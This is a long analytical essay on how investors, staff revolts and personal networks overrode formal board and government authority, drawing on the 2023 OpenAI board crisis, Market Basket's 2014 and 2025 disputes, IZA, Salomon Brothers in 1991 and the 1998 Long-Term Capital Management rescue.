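Outside pressure restored Altman and removed Kalanick and Neumann. The financiers backed whichever outcome they thought would protect their investment. Microsoft thought that OpenAI's value would leave with Altman and his colleagues, whereas Uber's investors had come to see Kalanick as the danger to their investment. At OpenAI, the people who gave way were directors whom nobody outside the board could remove, while at Uber and WeWork they were founders with special voting rights.

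A common explanation is that the side with the money wins when a company needs new capital. WeWork fits this well, since it had weeks of cash left and only a few possible rescuers, and the one it chose dictated most of the terms. MPower, the student lender whose creditors took control in 2025, fits too.

Uber does not fit the explanation that investors gain power over a chief executive when the company needs their capital. It had about $7 billion in cash in the spring of 2017, enough to cover its 2016 loss of $2.8 billion two and a half times. The five investors who demanded its chief executive's resignation were not offering new money or threatening to withdraw money they had promised. Uber's eventual need to raise money in the public markets may have mattered, but almost every fast-growing start-up will need capital eventually, so that need cannot be used to predict which chief executives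 will be forced out.

OpenAI fits this pattern only in part. It was waiting for money and computing power from Microsoft, and no other investor was likely to replace $10 billion quickly. But the threat of losing the staff moved the directors, and there is no public evidence that Microsoft threatened to withhold its money. Thrive's tender offer would have paid employees for their shares rather than funding OpenAI, so the employees stood to lose the cash if it fell through.

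A supplier's leverage over a company can be judged by how long the company could manage without it and whether it could find another. OpenAI's position improved on both counts after the 2023 crisis. In October 2024 it raised $6.6 billion from several investors. It also arranged a $4.4 billion credit line with a group of banks and gained the right to buy some computing power from suppliers other than Microsoft. The Competition and Markets Authority cited these changes as reasons to think that Microsoft did not control OpenAI. Although OpenAI needed far more capital by then than in 2023, it depended less on any one source.

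Three cases are too few to settle the question, especially since they are famous because the financiers got their way. A board that needed money and ignored its investors without harm would have attracted much less attention. Even a desperate need for capital means only that directors must listen to whoever can provide it. If Nadella had believed the directors' account of Altman, OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft could have helped them keep him out.

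## How staff can reverse a board's decision

Microsoft's job offer frightened OpenAI's directors because nearly all the staff seemed ready to take it. Signing a threat to leave is safer as one of seven hundred signatories than as one of ten, so employees deciding whether to sign have to guess how many others will.

### Why similar groups can behave differently

The sociologist Mark Granovetter modelled how people decide whether to join a collective action in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). A person's threshold is the number or share of others who must act before the benefits of joining begin to outweigh the drawbacks for that person. Granovetter wrote mostly about riots but also applied the model to strikes, and he expected teachers without tenure to have higher thresholds than those with it.

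In his best-known example, 100 people stand in a square, and their thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each number. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window without waiting for anyone. The person with threshold 1 then joins, followed by the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 riot. If someone with threshold 2 takes the place of the person with threshold 1, the first person still breaks a window, but everyone else is waiting for at least two others, so no one joins.

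The average thresholds of the two crowds differ by only 0.01. Granovetter imagined newspapers blaming a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker in the second. He warned against using a group's behavior to infer what its members wanted.

Friendship can also change the result. Suppose a woman will join once half the crowd has, and 48 of its 100 members have joined. She has 20 friends in the crowd, 15 of whom have joined, and she gives a friend twice the weight of a stranger. To her it looks as if 63 out of 120 have joined, or 52.5%, so she joins too.

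Small gaps in the thresholds probably affect real groups less than they affect the crowd in the square. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in individual behavior makes the outcome less sensitive to these gaps. They also examined how collective action can succeed when the group has little interest in the result, so even a nearly unanimous letter may not reflect strong feelings.

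A job guarantee can close the gap that stopped the second crowd. Suppose it lowers everyone's threshold by one. The two people who were waiting for two others now need only one, so both follow the first person. Three people are enough for the next two to join, and so on until all 100 have joined.

An employee might value signing at 20 and stand to lose 100 if her bosses retaliated. She thinks retaliation is certain if she signs alone, and that the risk falls steadily as more colleagues sign, reaching zero when all of them have. She will therefore sign once 80% of her colleagues have. If another company guarantees her a job, cutting her possible loss to 25, she will sign once 20% have.

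Staff value a campaign's success more when a payout depends on it. If an employee would lose a large share sale unless the campaign succeeds, and signing is now worth 50 to her, the chance of success she needs before signing falls from 80% to 50%, even without a job guarantee. But one signature among hundreds hardly changes the campaign's chances, and if it succeeds she gets the payout whether or not she signs. A job guarantee probably does more to get people to sign because it directly reduces their own risk.

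### The letter to OpenAI's directors

The employees' letter became public on Monday, November 20, 2023, and Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* printed it in full. The signatories complained that the directors had never given written evidence for their allegations, had negotiated in bad faith and had replaced Mira Murati against the company's interests. They demanded that every director resign, that the board appoint two new lead independent directors, "such as Bret Taylor and Will Hurd", and that it reinstate Altman and Brockman. Otherwise they would leave "imminently" for Microsoft, which had assured them it had positions for everyone.

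The employees got most of what they asked for, although Adam D'Angelo kept his seat and Hurd did not return. Signing was a smaller commitment than resigning, because the employees wrote only that they "may choose to resign" and nobody had to hand in notice that day. It is unknown how many would have gone to Microsoft.

Counts of the letter's signatories differ mainly because the list was still growing. Neowin reported nearly 500 from a staff of more than 700, and Fortune (2023) reported more than 500 of 700. Silicon Republic counted 599 in a published copy. By Tuesday at least 725 of about 770 had signed, according to Good Morning America's *Hundreds of OpenAI workers threaten to leave after Sam Altman ousted* (2023). The final figure usually given is 745 of 770, almost 97% of the staff. A threshold model would predict this growth, but the growth is weak evidence for the model because people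 who were asleep when the letter went round would also have signed late.

Murati's name was first on the published list, followed by those of two other senior executives, Brad Lightcap and Jason Kwon. Sutskever's was twelfth. The order may not show who signed when, since organisers often put senior names at the top. But anyone who opened the document later would immediately see that the managers who would normally punish an employee for signing had signed it themselves, so the risk of retaliation was very small.

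Sutskever's signature was the most surprising. He had voted to dismiss Altman three days earlier and, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), had spent about a year gathering evidence against him. On Monday he posted that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions and would do everything he could to reunite the company. *Sutskever's concerns about OpenAI collapse led to his turnaround on Altman* (Hemmadi, 2026) quotes his explanation at trial: "I felt that, had I not done this, the company would be destroyed."

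After Ilya Sutskever changed sides, the other three directors still held a majority on the four-member board. They had not signed the employees' letter and could lawfully have refused every demand in it. But they had lost the only director among them who worked at OpenAI, and he had written much of their case against Sam Altman.

### What moved the signatories

Almost everyone signed, including old friends of Altman and people who had complained about him, so it is hard to tell from the signatures why they did. Testing the explanations requires other evidence, such as who acted before it was safe and what people said when they had less reason to please anyone.

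Loyalty best explains the first resignations. Brockman and three senior researchers quit on the Friday, before Microsoft had offered anyone a job. Loyalty is a weaker explanation for the employees' letter, which did not praise Altman and was mostly about the directors' conduct. Murati and Sutskever also signed it, though they had supplied the evidence against him and had no obvious reason to do so out of personal devotion.

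The staff had a financial reason to want Altman back, since his return would protect the planned share sale. Carrying out their threat to leave would have been expensive, though, because a mass departure would have made their OpenAI shares nearly worthless, and Microsoft did not publicly promise matching pay until Tuesday, when most of them had already signed. An employee who cared only about money could therefore have signed while hoping never to leave. Sutskever testified that he was not concerned about losing his equity that Saturday, but his lawyer stopped him from saying what it was worth. A better test of financial motive would compare how quickly employees with large and small holdings signed, but nobody seems to have published one.

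Fear of collapse has the most direct support. Besides giving his own explanation, Sutskever recalled OpenAI's executives telling the directors that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return. This fear can reinforce itself. An employee who thinks Altman deserved to be fired, but expects 700 colleagues to follow him, has good reason to sign, because otherwise she may be left at an empty company.

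Belief in the mission is harder to assess. The signatories opened with their work on AI safety and said the directors had undermined the mission. But they were threatening to join Microsoft, which answers to its shareholders, and that is hard to reconcile with a belief that a nonprofit had to control the technology. Some may have believed that keeping the team together mattered more than who owned it.

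Pressure from colleagues probably mattered most towards the end. Once 700 names were on a list that everyone could see, it was easy to notice who had not signed. Toner later said that many employees feared retaliation if they did not support Altman, though she had an obvious interest in saying so. Nobody held a secret ballot, which would have shown how much of the support was voluntary.

The 745 people probably did not all have the same motive. Loyalty probably started the revolt, and the job guarantee made it safe to join. After that, fear of being left behind could have brought in people with no strong view of Altman.

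### Market Basket in 2014

In 2014 the staff of Market Basket, a New England grocery chain, reversed the dismissal of its chief executive, Arthur T. Demoulas, without any outside company offering them jobs. Two branches of the Demoulas family owned the chain and had been suing each other since 1990. Arthur T. became chief executive in 2008 and ran the business very well, but he saw little need for a board and told the directors in 2012 that "there's only one boss in the company."

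*DSM HoldCo, Inc. v. Demoulas*, a ruling by the Delaware judge Laster (2026), gives the fullest account of what followed. In June 2014 a relative who had usually backed Arthur changed sides, which gave Arthur's cousins' branch of the family a majority of the shares. They replaced two directors, and the new board fired Arthur for failing to give it information or meet its members when asked.

Employees walked out for weeks, customers boycotted the stores and many suppliers refused to fill orders. The company lost hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue and came close to bankruptcy. In July Arthur proposed that he and his three sisters buy out their cousins. The two sides agreed on a price of $1.6 billion in August. Arthur and his sisters financed the purchase with debt, and he returned as chief executive.

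The cousins had a majority of the votes throughout, but their shares were losing value daily and Arthur was offering to buy them. OpenAI's outside directors were under similar pressure but had no shares to sell.

Arthur says he had nothing to do with the walkout. But his top lieutenant testified that Arthur had asked him more than once whether store managers would lock the doors if the other side of the family fired him. Laster compared Arthur to Henry II, who brought about Thomas Becket's murder without giving an explicit order. The testimony is good evidence that senior managers helped start the revolt, but it does not show that thousands of employees, let alone customers, were following instructions.

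### Market Basket in 2025

After the buyout, Arthur shut his three sisters out of the business too. He owned about 28% of the shares and each sister owned about 20%, so together they could outvote him. Between 2019 and 2023 the sisters elected three outside directors, Steven Collins, Jay Hachigian and Michael Keyes, who became a majority of the five-member board.

In August 2024 the directors asked Arthur for budgets, a say over building projects above $10 million, and presentations from managers other than him. They also asked him to help find a successor other than his children and not to celebrate the 2014 walkout. Five days later a large publicity campaign celebrated it. In January 2025 he pounded the table and asked each director in turn whether they would fire him.

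The directors then began to plan for Arthur's departure. Hachigian sounded out a possible interim chief executive, and he and Collins asked a recently retired executive whether the staff would walk out again. In April the directors heard that Arthur's lieutenants were pressing store managers to be ready to choose sides. They also learned that Arthur had paid employees $15 million in bonuses linked to 2014 without telling the board.

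They hired lawyers and three public relations firms. Because they expected Bill Shea, a director close to Arthur, to warn him, they formed an executive committee without Shea. On May 28 they suspended Arthur, his children and his main lieutenants, all with pay.

Arthur's publicist ran a website that published the directors' and sisters' contact details, and they received death threats. Two suspended lieutenants visited more than 25 company properties to rally employees, until the company obtained a court order against them. In August a *Boston Globe* op-ed called for a boycott, and the campaign promoted it. But Laster recorded no repeat of the 2014 walkout and found that the company was performing well after Arthur left.

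When mediation failed in September, the directors dismissed Arthur, made the chief financial officer interim chief executive and asked the Delaware court to confirm that the dismissal was valid. By the trial, Arthur no longer disputed that the directors had followed the legal rules, but he argued that they had acted in bad faith to help his sisters. Laster ruled against him on April 20, 2026.

The ruling gives boards a good deal of discretion. *There's Only One Boss* (2026), a summary by the law firm Goodwin, explains that directors who face a credible threat need not investigate every rumour before acting, or warn a chief executive in time for him to block them, but they must not actively deceive him. The board had made some mistakes. Barnard, Lindemuth and colleagues (2026), in *Delaware Court of Chancery Upholds CEO Termination Under the Business Judgment Rule*, note that the judge called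 some of the directors' changes to the minutes "questionable". The board's decision is still in force, and the directors kept their seats.

### Why the second revolt failed

The most important difference was probably who owned the shares. In 2014 Arthur could end the fight by joining his sisters to buy out his opponents. In 2025 the sisters were on the other side and held the majority, and Hachigian had already concluded that the four families would not agree to sell the whole company. A walkout would have hurt the business without giving Arthur an obvious way to regain control.

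Before any walkout began, the directors also suspended the people most likely to start one. This resembles removing the people with the lowest thresholds from Granovetter's crowd, although the suspended lieutenants kept trying to recruit others. Other executives took over the daily work, so employees had less reason to think the company would collapse. OpenAI's directors had left Altman's senior team in place and had not secured the support of Murati, the person they needed most.

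The precautions all came at once, so this evidence doesn't show which one mattered. The retired executive had already doubted in January, months before the suspensions, that a walkout would succeed. The staff may have been less willing to strike for Arthur a second time, or they may have liked him as much as ever but had too few people prepared to go first.

### Outside researchers at IZA

The Institute of Labor Economics in Germany, known as IZA, had a smaller revolt in the same month as OpenAI's. It employed a few dozen people but had more than 2,000 affiliated researchers around the world. The blog post *OpenAI, IZA, and The Limits of Formal Power* recounts that after IZA lost its main source of money, its board decided to merge it with another institute, briq. The board chose briq's head, Armin Falk, to run the combined institute instead of IZA's better-liked head, Simon Jäger. Hundreds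 of affiliates threatened to leave, and Falk withdrew.

These affiliates were neither employees nor a majority of the network, but much of IZA's value came from their names. Most of them had jobs at universities and other institutions, so they could resign without giving up much and didn't need an offer like Microsoft's. In both cases, the organisers collected names in a shared online document, which let each person see how many others had already joined. When people can easily see whether their threshold for joining has been met, a revolt can grow within hours.

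### An elite network or a check on the board

The OpenAI letter was partly the work of an elite network. Its signatories described the crisis largely from the leadership team's side, including the executives' negotiations with the directors and their suggestion that the directors resign. Altman and Nadella had arranged the alternative employer directly with each other. At Market Basket, Arthur's lieutenants had considered a walkout before his relatives fired him.

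But executives and investors cannot win the support of hundreds of employees just by phoning one another. In 2025 Arthur had many of the same allies and a paid publicist, but the stores kept running. Because employees can refuse to join a network, they can limit its power as well as add to it. They may also know better than the directors whether the company can function without its chief executive. Even Sutskever, who helped run OpenAI, misjudged how its staff would react.

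Staff are much less able to judge whether a chief executive has misled the board. Most OpenAI employees had not seen Sutskever's memo, and they complained that the directors would not give them evidence. They also owed their jobs to the executives listed at the top of the letter. Market Basket's boards fired Arthur in both years largely because he kept them uninformed and resisted their oversight, but cashiers with a good profit-sharing plan had no particular reason to object to that.

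## Who chooses the new directors and the investigators

OpenAI's employees demanded Altman's return and a new board. His return ended the crisis, but the choice of directors had longer-lasting effects, because the new board would decide who investigated his dismissal, whether he regained his board seat and who else joined. OpenAI's directors chose their own successors, so any two members of a three-person board could fill every new seat.

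### The text thread of November 21, 2023

On the Tuesday of the crisis, Altman discussed possible directors by text with two Microsoft executives, Satya Nadella and Kevin Scott. Nadella later added Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, to the thread. The first public version had most of the names blacked out. An unredacted version came out with Nadella's testimony in May 2026, and GeekWire reported the names.

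Altman wrote that morning that he had "a positive update, ish". He hoped for a board of five, and Emmett Shear, the interim chief executive, was talking to the remaining directors. Nadella asked whether the plan was still Larry Summers, one other person and "you three". Altman replied that Summers was confirmed and that the other seats were "still up in air", according to GeekWire's earlier report on the redacted thread.

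Scott gave a "strong strong no" to Diane Greene, who used to run Google's cloud business. He suggested Bing Gordon, a venture capitalist and video game executive, but Nadella pointed out that Gordon had been a director of Amazon for 14 years. Nadella told the court that he had objected to both because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors in AI.

The Microsoft executives suggested many other candidates. Nadella named Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former chief executive of the Gates Foundation, and Ursula Burns, who used to run Xerox and whom Travis Kalanick had put on Uber's board in 2017. Smith proposed Anne Sweeney, formerly of Disney, and Leslie Kilgore, formerly of Netflix. Scott approved of Kilgore, who had been on the board of LinkedIn, his old employer. He suggested six more people, including LinkedIn's former chief executive, Jeff Weiner, and joked that he could leave Microsoft for six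 months and take a seat. He also called Belinda Johnson, a former senior executive at Airbnb, "great". Airbnb's co-founder Brian Chesky was advising Altman that week.

The executives could consider more than a dozen candidates in a day because they already knew many of them, or knew people who did. But candidates found this way tend to resemble the people suggesting them. When Musk's lawyer asked why none of Nadella's suggestions had a background in safety, Nadella said he did not think safety was the problem. He wanted a board with "the right sort of maturity", so that OpenAI would not "blow up".

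Later that day Altman proposed a board of three: Bret Taylor, Summers and Adam D'Angelo. Altman would return as chief executive without a board seat, and Taylor would handle the investigation into his firing. Smith thought the plan was too risky. "Your future would be decided by Larry," he wrote, calling Summers smart "but so mercurial". After talking with Summers, Altman said he would accept it. He added that "it's bullshit but i want to save this", and asked whether the others could live with it. Nadella asked for Summers's phone number. Altman later thanked the group and said he looked forward to "a long-term configuration you can really depend on". OpenAI announced his return that night.

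### Advice or a veto

Musk's lawyers argued that the thread showed how much influence Microsoft had over the nonprofit's board without any formal role on it. GeekWire had earlier described something close to a "shadow veto". Nadella testified that Altman and other OpenAI insiders had started the discussions and that the board could have ignored him, GeekWire reported. Asked what Microsoft could have done if the board had ignored its recommendations, he answered "None", according to The American Bazaar. The jury decided the case on the deadline for suing, so it did not have to choose between these interpretations.

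The appointments give each side some support. Microsoft suggested 13 or 14 people, but none of them joined the first new board, and Summers joined despite Smith's doubts. Greene and Gordon stayed off, but Microsoft itself had suggested Gordon, so only the objection to Greene could have blocked someone else's candidate. That objection would matter a good deal if the outgoing directors had wanted her, and much less if Altman was only trying out names. Desmond-Hellmann joined in March 2024, but she was a prominent candidate whom the new directors could easily have found themselves, so her appointment is weak evidence that Nadella placed her on the board.

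Nadella was right about Microsoft's formal authority, but his answer does not explain why Altman, while negotiating with his own board, asked three people with no vote whether they could accept the result. Microsoft supplied OpenAI's money and computers and had just offered jobs to all of OpenAI's staff. The objection to Greene also served Microsoft's interests more clearly than OpenAI's. It was fair to worry that a director close to a rival might see confidential plans. But OpenAI was dangerously dependent on one supplier of computing power, and a director who knew another supplier well could have been useful to it. An independent board would have weighed that risk against that benefit itself.

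Altman's role is more troubling than Microsoft's. He was negotiating with the directors, consulting Microsoft and leading the staff's campaign, which made him a broker in Burt's sense. He was also discussing who should investigate him. The list he sent to Microsoft probably reflected what the directors would accept, so he did not simply pick the people who would judge him. Still, he knew what every side would accept, while the directors had to deal with him without knowing what Microsoft had told him.

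### What the outgoing directors obtained

The old board still had to vote for the settlement. Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman Day 9* (2026) reports that the board's members, including Sutskever, voted to reinstate Altman. When OpenAI's lawyer questioned him, Altman agreed that the outgoing board had technically fired him, rehired him and appointed the new directors. California Insider's *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk* also reports that he said on a podcast that the board had the legal ability to fire him but that "in practice it didn't quite work". He called this "its own kind of governance failure".

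Nobody could replace the directors without their consent, so they had bargaining power until the end. The final terms kept D'Angelo on the board, did not return Altman or Brockman to it, and provided for an outside inquiry. Nadella's phrase "you three" suggests he had expected Altman to be on the board, and Altman's complaint about the terms suggests he gave up something he wanted.

However, most of the people who had won these concessions were leaving, and their successors could undo the concessions. Fortune (2023) reported on November 22, citing The Verge's sources, that the initial board would create a bigger one, on which both Altman and Microsoft wanted seats. Microsoft soon got a non-voting observer. Altman and Taylor told the staff this in *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board*, and said that the three directors would expand the board and oversee the review.

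On November 30, 2023, Taylor (2023) wrote that he intended to "step away" once the transitional work was finished and leave oversight to his colleagues. In May 2026 he was still the chair. He may have had good reasons to change his mind, but the settlement did not require him to leave, and a director appointed in a crisis can easily become permanent.

### The WilmerHale review

Taylor and Summers formed the committee that commissioned the inquiry. D'Angelo was not a member, which was sensible because he had voted for the dismissal and would be a witness. The committee interviewed several law firms and hired WilmerHale on December 8, 2023. The firm's lawyers read more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews, including with the former directors. OpenAI published a short summary of the findings when the review ended in March 2024.

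Parts of the summary favour the old board. WilmerHale concluded that the directors' November 17 announcement had accurately described their decision and reasons, and that they had acted within their "broad discretion". It also found that they had rushed, without warning key stakeholders, making a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. They had expected the dismissal to ease management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise OpenAI. WilmerHale attributed the decision to a loss of trust. It did not think the cause was worry about how safe or secure the products were, how fast OpenAI was developing them, the state of its finances, or what it had told investors, customers and business partners.

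None of this settles whether Altman misled the directors. WilmerHale found that his conduct "did not mandate removal", but a board may dismiss a chief executive in many cases where it does not have to, so he could have misled the directors without obliging them to remove him. Fortune's *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (2024) pointed out at the time that the summary did not explain what had caused the loss of trust.

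OpenAI has published no fuller report. WilmerHale briefed the committee several times, but the public has not seen what it said about particular allegations, such as Toner's complaint about the GPT-4 safety approvals. Such secrecy is normal. Jason de Bretteville, a lawyer who advises boards, said in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probe Is WilmerHale Test After College President Debacle* (2023) that boards like to use law firms because attorney-client privilege protects the findings, and that publishing them is generally not in a company's interest. Another lawyer, Simon Gaugush, said the OpenAI inquiry felt "more like a showpiece" to restore the confidence of investors and staff. James Park, a law professor, warned that secrecy could make OpenAI look as if it had something to hide.

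When Toner repeated her criticisms in 2024, Taylor and Summers relied on the review in a public reply, quoted in *OpenAI Helen Toner Speaks*. They regretted that she "continues to revisit issues" that the review had "thoroughly examined", and wrote that they had found Altman "highly forthcoming". Readers had no way to check whether the review had been thorough. Altman's openness with Taylor and Summers is weak evidence about his conduct in 2023, because a chief executive has every reason to be forthcoming with the people reviewing his dismissal.

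A forum commenter in *An OA update* had heard that the investigators were not offering witnesses confidentiality and were looking narrowly at the firing. This is secondhand, and OpenAI's summary partly contradicts it, since WilmerHale also examined issues it had identified itself. Altman was running the company again throughout the review, so confidentiality would have mattered a great deal to employees who gave evidence against him.

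His reinstatement also made it much harder for the committee to conclude that he had lied to the board than to clear him. If it had found that he lied, it would have had to either dismiss him again, only months after nearly the whole staff had threatened to leave over the first dismissal, or explain why he was staying. Even two honest members could hardly have ignored those consequences.

On the day OpenAI published the summary, the board expressed "full confidence" in Altman and Brockman and restored the seat Altman had agreed to give up less than four months earlier. It also elected Desmond-Hellmann; Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Fidji Simo, chief executive of the grocery delivery company Instacart. Of the seven directors, only D'Angelo had served without a break since before the crisis. The board also tightened its conflict-of-interest policy and set up an anonymous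 whistleblower hotline. Murati and Sutskever could have used such a hotline in 2023, but a complaint would have helped only if the directors who received it were willing to act.

### Summers's appointment and resignation

OpenAI chose Larry Summers, a former US Treasury Secretary and president of Harvard, for his deep ties to Wall Street and Washington, according to *Larry Summers steps down from OpenAI board over Epstein ties* (Metz, 2025). In November 2023 OpenAI needed to reassure investors, staff and officials within days, and a well-known director could do that faster than an unknown one.

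In November 2025 a committee of the US House of Representatives released Summers's correspondence with Jeffrey Epstein, the late sex offender. On Monday, November 17, Summers said he was "deeply ashamed" of having kept in touch with Epstein and would step back from public commitments. By Wednesday he had resigned from OpenAI's board. Kruesi and Ramer (2025) reported that day that Harvard had reopened an investigation into his connections with Epstein.

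The emails had nothing to do with OpenAI and do not show that he did his work there badly. Smith's worry about his temperament was a separate matter, and a longer search might not have found the emails either. But his reputation had been a large part of his value to the board, and it collapsed in a few days. By 2025 OpenAI had enough other directors to manage without him. If he had resigned in January 2024, the board would have had two members and the committee overseeing the inquiry only one.

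The review is also harder to defend without him. Because OpenAI published so little of the evidence, outsiders had to accept the conclusions based largely on trust in Taylor and Summers. A detailed report would have been just as persuasive after either of them left. Theranos's investors had similarly relied on famous directors.

### What an independent process would have required

An independent selection would have started with a list of candidates from someone other than Altman, Microsoft or the directors who had fired him. Each side could have objected to a candidate with a conflict of interest, but would have had to give its reasons to the other side too. The first directors could have served a fixed term, perhaps six months, with no right to a permanent seat, which would have required Taylor to leave as he had said he planned to.

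Lack of time was the main obstacle to a proper search for new directors. Nobody could have run one on November 21 while employees were threatening to leave "imminently", whereas Altman's contacts could produce a dozen names in an afternoon. The directors would have needed their own candidates before they dismissed him. The settlement still produced a more balanced board than one made up of Altman's friends, since D'Angelo had voted to remove him and Smith feared that Summers might support a second dismissal. Its weakness was that the three directors on the new board could choose all the others without any further check.

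The committee could have asked WilmerHale to decide, for each occasion the directors complained about, whether Altman had misled them. It could have promised witnesses confidentiality, committed to publishing the findings before it knew them, and made Altman's seat depend on the result. Publishing such findings carries legal risk, and OpenAI was facing a lawsuit from Musk by the time the review ended. But some companies still publish them. Starbucks, for example, released a law firm's civil rights audit after accusations of racial bias.

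Market Basket's directors went further in 2025 and asked a court to rule on their dismissal of Arthur Demoulas. Neither side picked the judge, both could question witnesses, and the judge's account of the evidence is public. The case took about seven months. The directors could wait because the shops were running normally and Demoulas was no longer in charge.

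## Personal networks when the formal authority is a government

OpenAI's directors gave way because outsiders controlled the company's computing power and could hire away its staff. Nobody has that leverage over the US Treasury or the Commerce Department. Taxes and borrowing fund them, no shareholder can remove the officials in charge, and people who disobey the departments risk prosecution. Still, some people who telephone officials get much of what they ask for.

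### Salomon Brothers and the Treasury, August 1991

Salomon Brothers was a Wall Street firm and a major trader of US government bonds. The Treasury sells new bonds at auction, and its rules let each firm bid for at most 35% of an issue. In December 1990 and February 1991 a Salomon trader, Paul Mozer, bid for the full 35%, submitted more bids in the names of customers who had not authorised them, and kept the bonds for Salomon. His superiors learned of the February bids in late April. They agreed to tell the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, the part of the central bank that deals with Wall Street, but did not do so until August.

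*Warren Buffett's wild ride at Salomon* (Loomis, 1997) gives an hour-by-hour account of what followed. Loomis is a friend of Buffett and owned shares in his company, Berkshire Hathaway, so she tells the story largely from his side. Berkshire had invested $700 million in Salomon, and Buffett sat on Salomon's board. When the chairman, John Gutfreund, and the president, Tom Strauss, decided to resign, Buffett agreed to run the firm for $1 a year.

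Salomon had about $150 billion in assets and only $4 billion in shareholders' equity, so a fall of less than 3% in the value of its assets would have wiped out the shareholders. Most of its other funding was short-term debt, which lenders could refuse to renew. On Thursday, August 15, investors rushed to sell Salomon's notes back to it. The firm bought about $700 million of them and then stopped.

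The regulators were angrier than Buffett knew. Two days earlier, the New York Fed had sent Salomon a letter questioning whether it would keep doing business with the firm. Gerald Corrigan, the New York Fed's president, expected the directors to read the letter and replace the management. Gutfreund never showed it to them, so Corrigan took their inaction for defiance. Salomon's directors, like OpenAI's, depended on the chief executive for information, and in this case they lost a regulator's goodwill as a result.

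Just before 10 a.m. on Sunday, August 18, the Treasury phoned to say it was barring Salomon from bidding in government bond auctions for itself or its customers. Buffett thought lenders would abandon the firm as soon as the Japanese markets opened that afternoon, New York time. He called the Treasury, but the news was out by the time he got through.

Nicholas Brady, the Treasury Secretary and a friendly acquaintance of Buffett's, called him. Buffett told Brady that Salomon was calling in bankruptcy lawyers and that its collapse could spread through the world's financial system. Brady was sympathetic but thought this far-fetched. He kept calling back, and in the afternoon Corrigan joined the calls. Corrigan had supported the ban on Salomon's bidding, but he took the talk of bankruptcy seriously and suggested that the officials confer among themselves. At 2:30 p.m. Jerome Powell, a Treasury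 official who later chaired the Federal Reserve, read Buffett a new statement that allowed Salomon to bid for itself again, but not for its customers.

Buffett offered to take charge of the disgraced Salomon and let Treasury officials know that he would not do so if it went bankrupt. The regulators wanted the firm punished, but they also wanted someone they trusted to clean it up. Buffett had no money or votes to withhold from the Treasury, but he could refuse the job. This exit option was a smaller version of the threat that OpenAI's staff made in 2023.

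Buffett also offered cooperation, although Loomis does not describe it as a condition of that Sunday's reversal. In September he told a congressional committee that he believed in "tough rules, tough cops and tough prosecutors" and promised investigators full cooperation (Los Angeles Times, 1991). Salomon later settled for $290 million, and according to TIME, the government chose not to bring criminal charges. Loomis credits the firm's cooperation for that outcome.

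The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Punishes Salomon, Rescinds Harsh Penalty* reported that the Treasury "backed down" after Buffett's call to Brady. In Loomis's longer account, Buffett's friendship with Brady mattered less. It got Buffett a hearing, but Brady did not change his mind until Corrigan did. On the Friday, Corrigan had warned Buffett not to go around him to "Washington friends". Another Salomon executive, John Meriwether, reached the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission that Sunday, but the chairman called the firm "rotten to the core" and gave him no help.

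Nobody can know whether Salomon's bankruptcy would have done the damage Buffett predicted. Berkshire had $700 million in the firm, which gave him a motive to believe the worst, but Corrigan had no such stake and also found the danger believable.

### Long-Term Capital Management, September 1998

Meriwether had resigned from Salomon the day before the ban. He later founded Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund (a lightly regulated investment fund for the wealthy) that opened in 1994. It borrowed heavily to bet that unusual gaps between the prices of similar investments would close, and earned more than 40% in both 1995 and 1996. In August 1998 Russia stopped paying some of its debts, and the gaps widened worldwide. By the end of that month the fund had lost 52% for the year.

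The New York Fed had no power to regulate Long-Term Capital Management or order anyone to rescue it, and used its contacts instead. Its president, William McDonough (1998), told Congress that the fund's partners had phoned him early in September to warn him of their difficulties. On Friday, September 18, he called senior people on Wall Street, and everyone he spoke to brought up worries about the fund. That Sunday, a team from the New York Fed and the Treasury visited the fund's offices and found that its positions were far larger than market participants had thought.

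On Tuesday morning Peter Fisher, one of McDonough's colleagues, met three firms that knew the fund well: Goldman Sachs, Merrill Lynch and J.P. Morgan. The Swiss bank UBS soon joined them. They considered taking over the fund's investments directly, decided this was not feasible, and drafted a plan for a group of firms to put in new money. Thirteen firms discussed it that evening.

Buffett's Berkshire Hathaway made a rival offer on Wednesday together with the insurer AIG and Goldman Sachs, which was also helping to plan the joint rescue. McDonough suspended the talks until the offer lapsed at 12:30 p.m. After five more hours of bargaining, 14 firms agreed to put in about $3.6 billion of their own money, though CBS News' *Greenspan Backs Fund Rescue* reported $3.75 billion. Two firms refused. The new investors took control of the fund, and its original owners lost most of their stake.

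The New York Fed was a broker in Burt's sense, with access to the fund, its lenders and foreign central banks. It also solved a problem the firms had struggled to solve alone. Suppose a collapse would cost each of 14 firms $400 million, and a rescue needs $250 million from each. All 14 gain if they all pay. But any one firm does better if it stays out and the other 13 cover its share, and if several firms reason this way, the rescue fails. When a central banker gathers the firms in one room, each can see who is refusing.

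### Speed, trust and the charge of favouritism

Formal procedure would have been too slow in both cases. If Long-Term Capital had defaulted, its more than 75 trading partners would all have rushed to close their trades with it, long before a bankruptcy judge could have studied the accounts. The New York Fed helped arrange a rescue within four days of its visit. At Salomon, a formal letter that never reached the directors had made matters worse, and a few phone calls partly repaired the damage.

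Trust also helped. The fund's partners voluntarily showed officials their books, presumably because they expected fair treatment. But misplaced trust had helped create the danger. McDonough thought the partners' reputations as traders and economists had made other firms more willing to deal with them, and he questioned whether lenders had checked the fund properly.

Critics objected that the government was using its influence to help people who were already rich. Paul Volcker, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, asked why it should help a private investor. The Congressional Research Service's *Systemic Risk And The Long-Term Capital Management Rescue* acknowledges that a hedge fund's survival is not normally a public concern, but explains that Long-Term Capital Management had borrowed so much that its failure seemed to threaten the wider economy. Alan Greenspan, the Federal Reserve's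 chairman at the time, said the central bank's efforts were "designed solely" to make an orderly private solution more likely. He gave his full defence in *Private-sector refinancing of the large hedge fund, Long-Term Capital Management* (1998).

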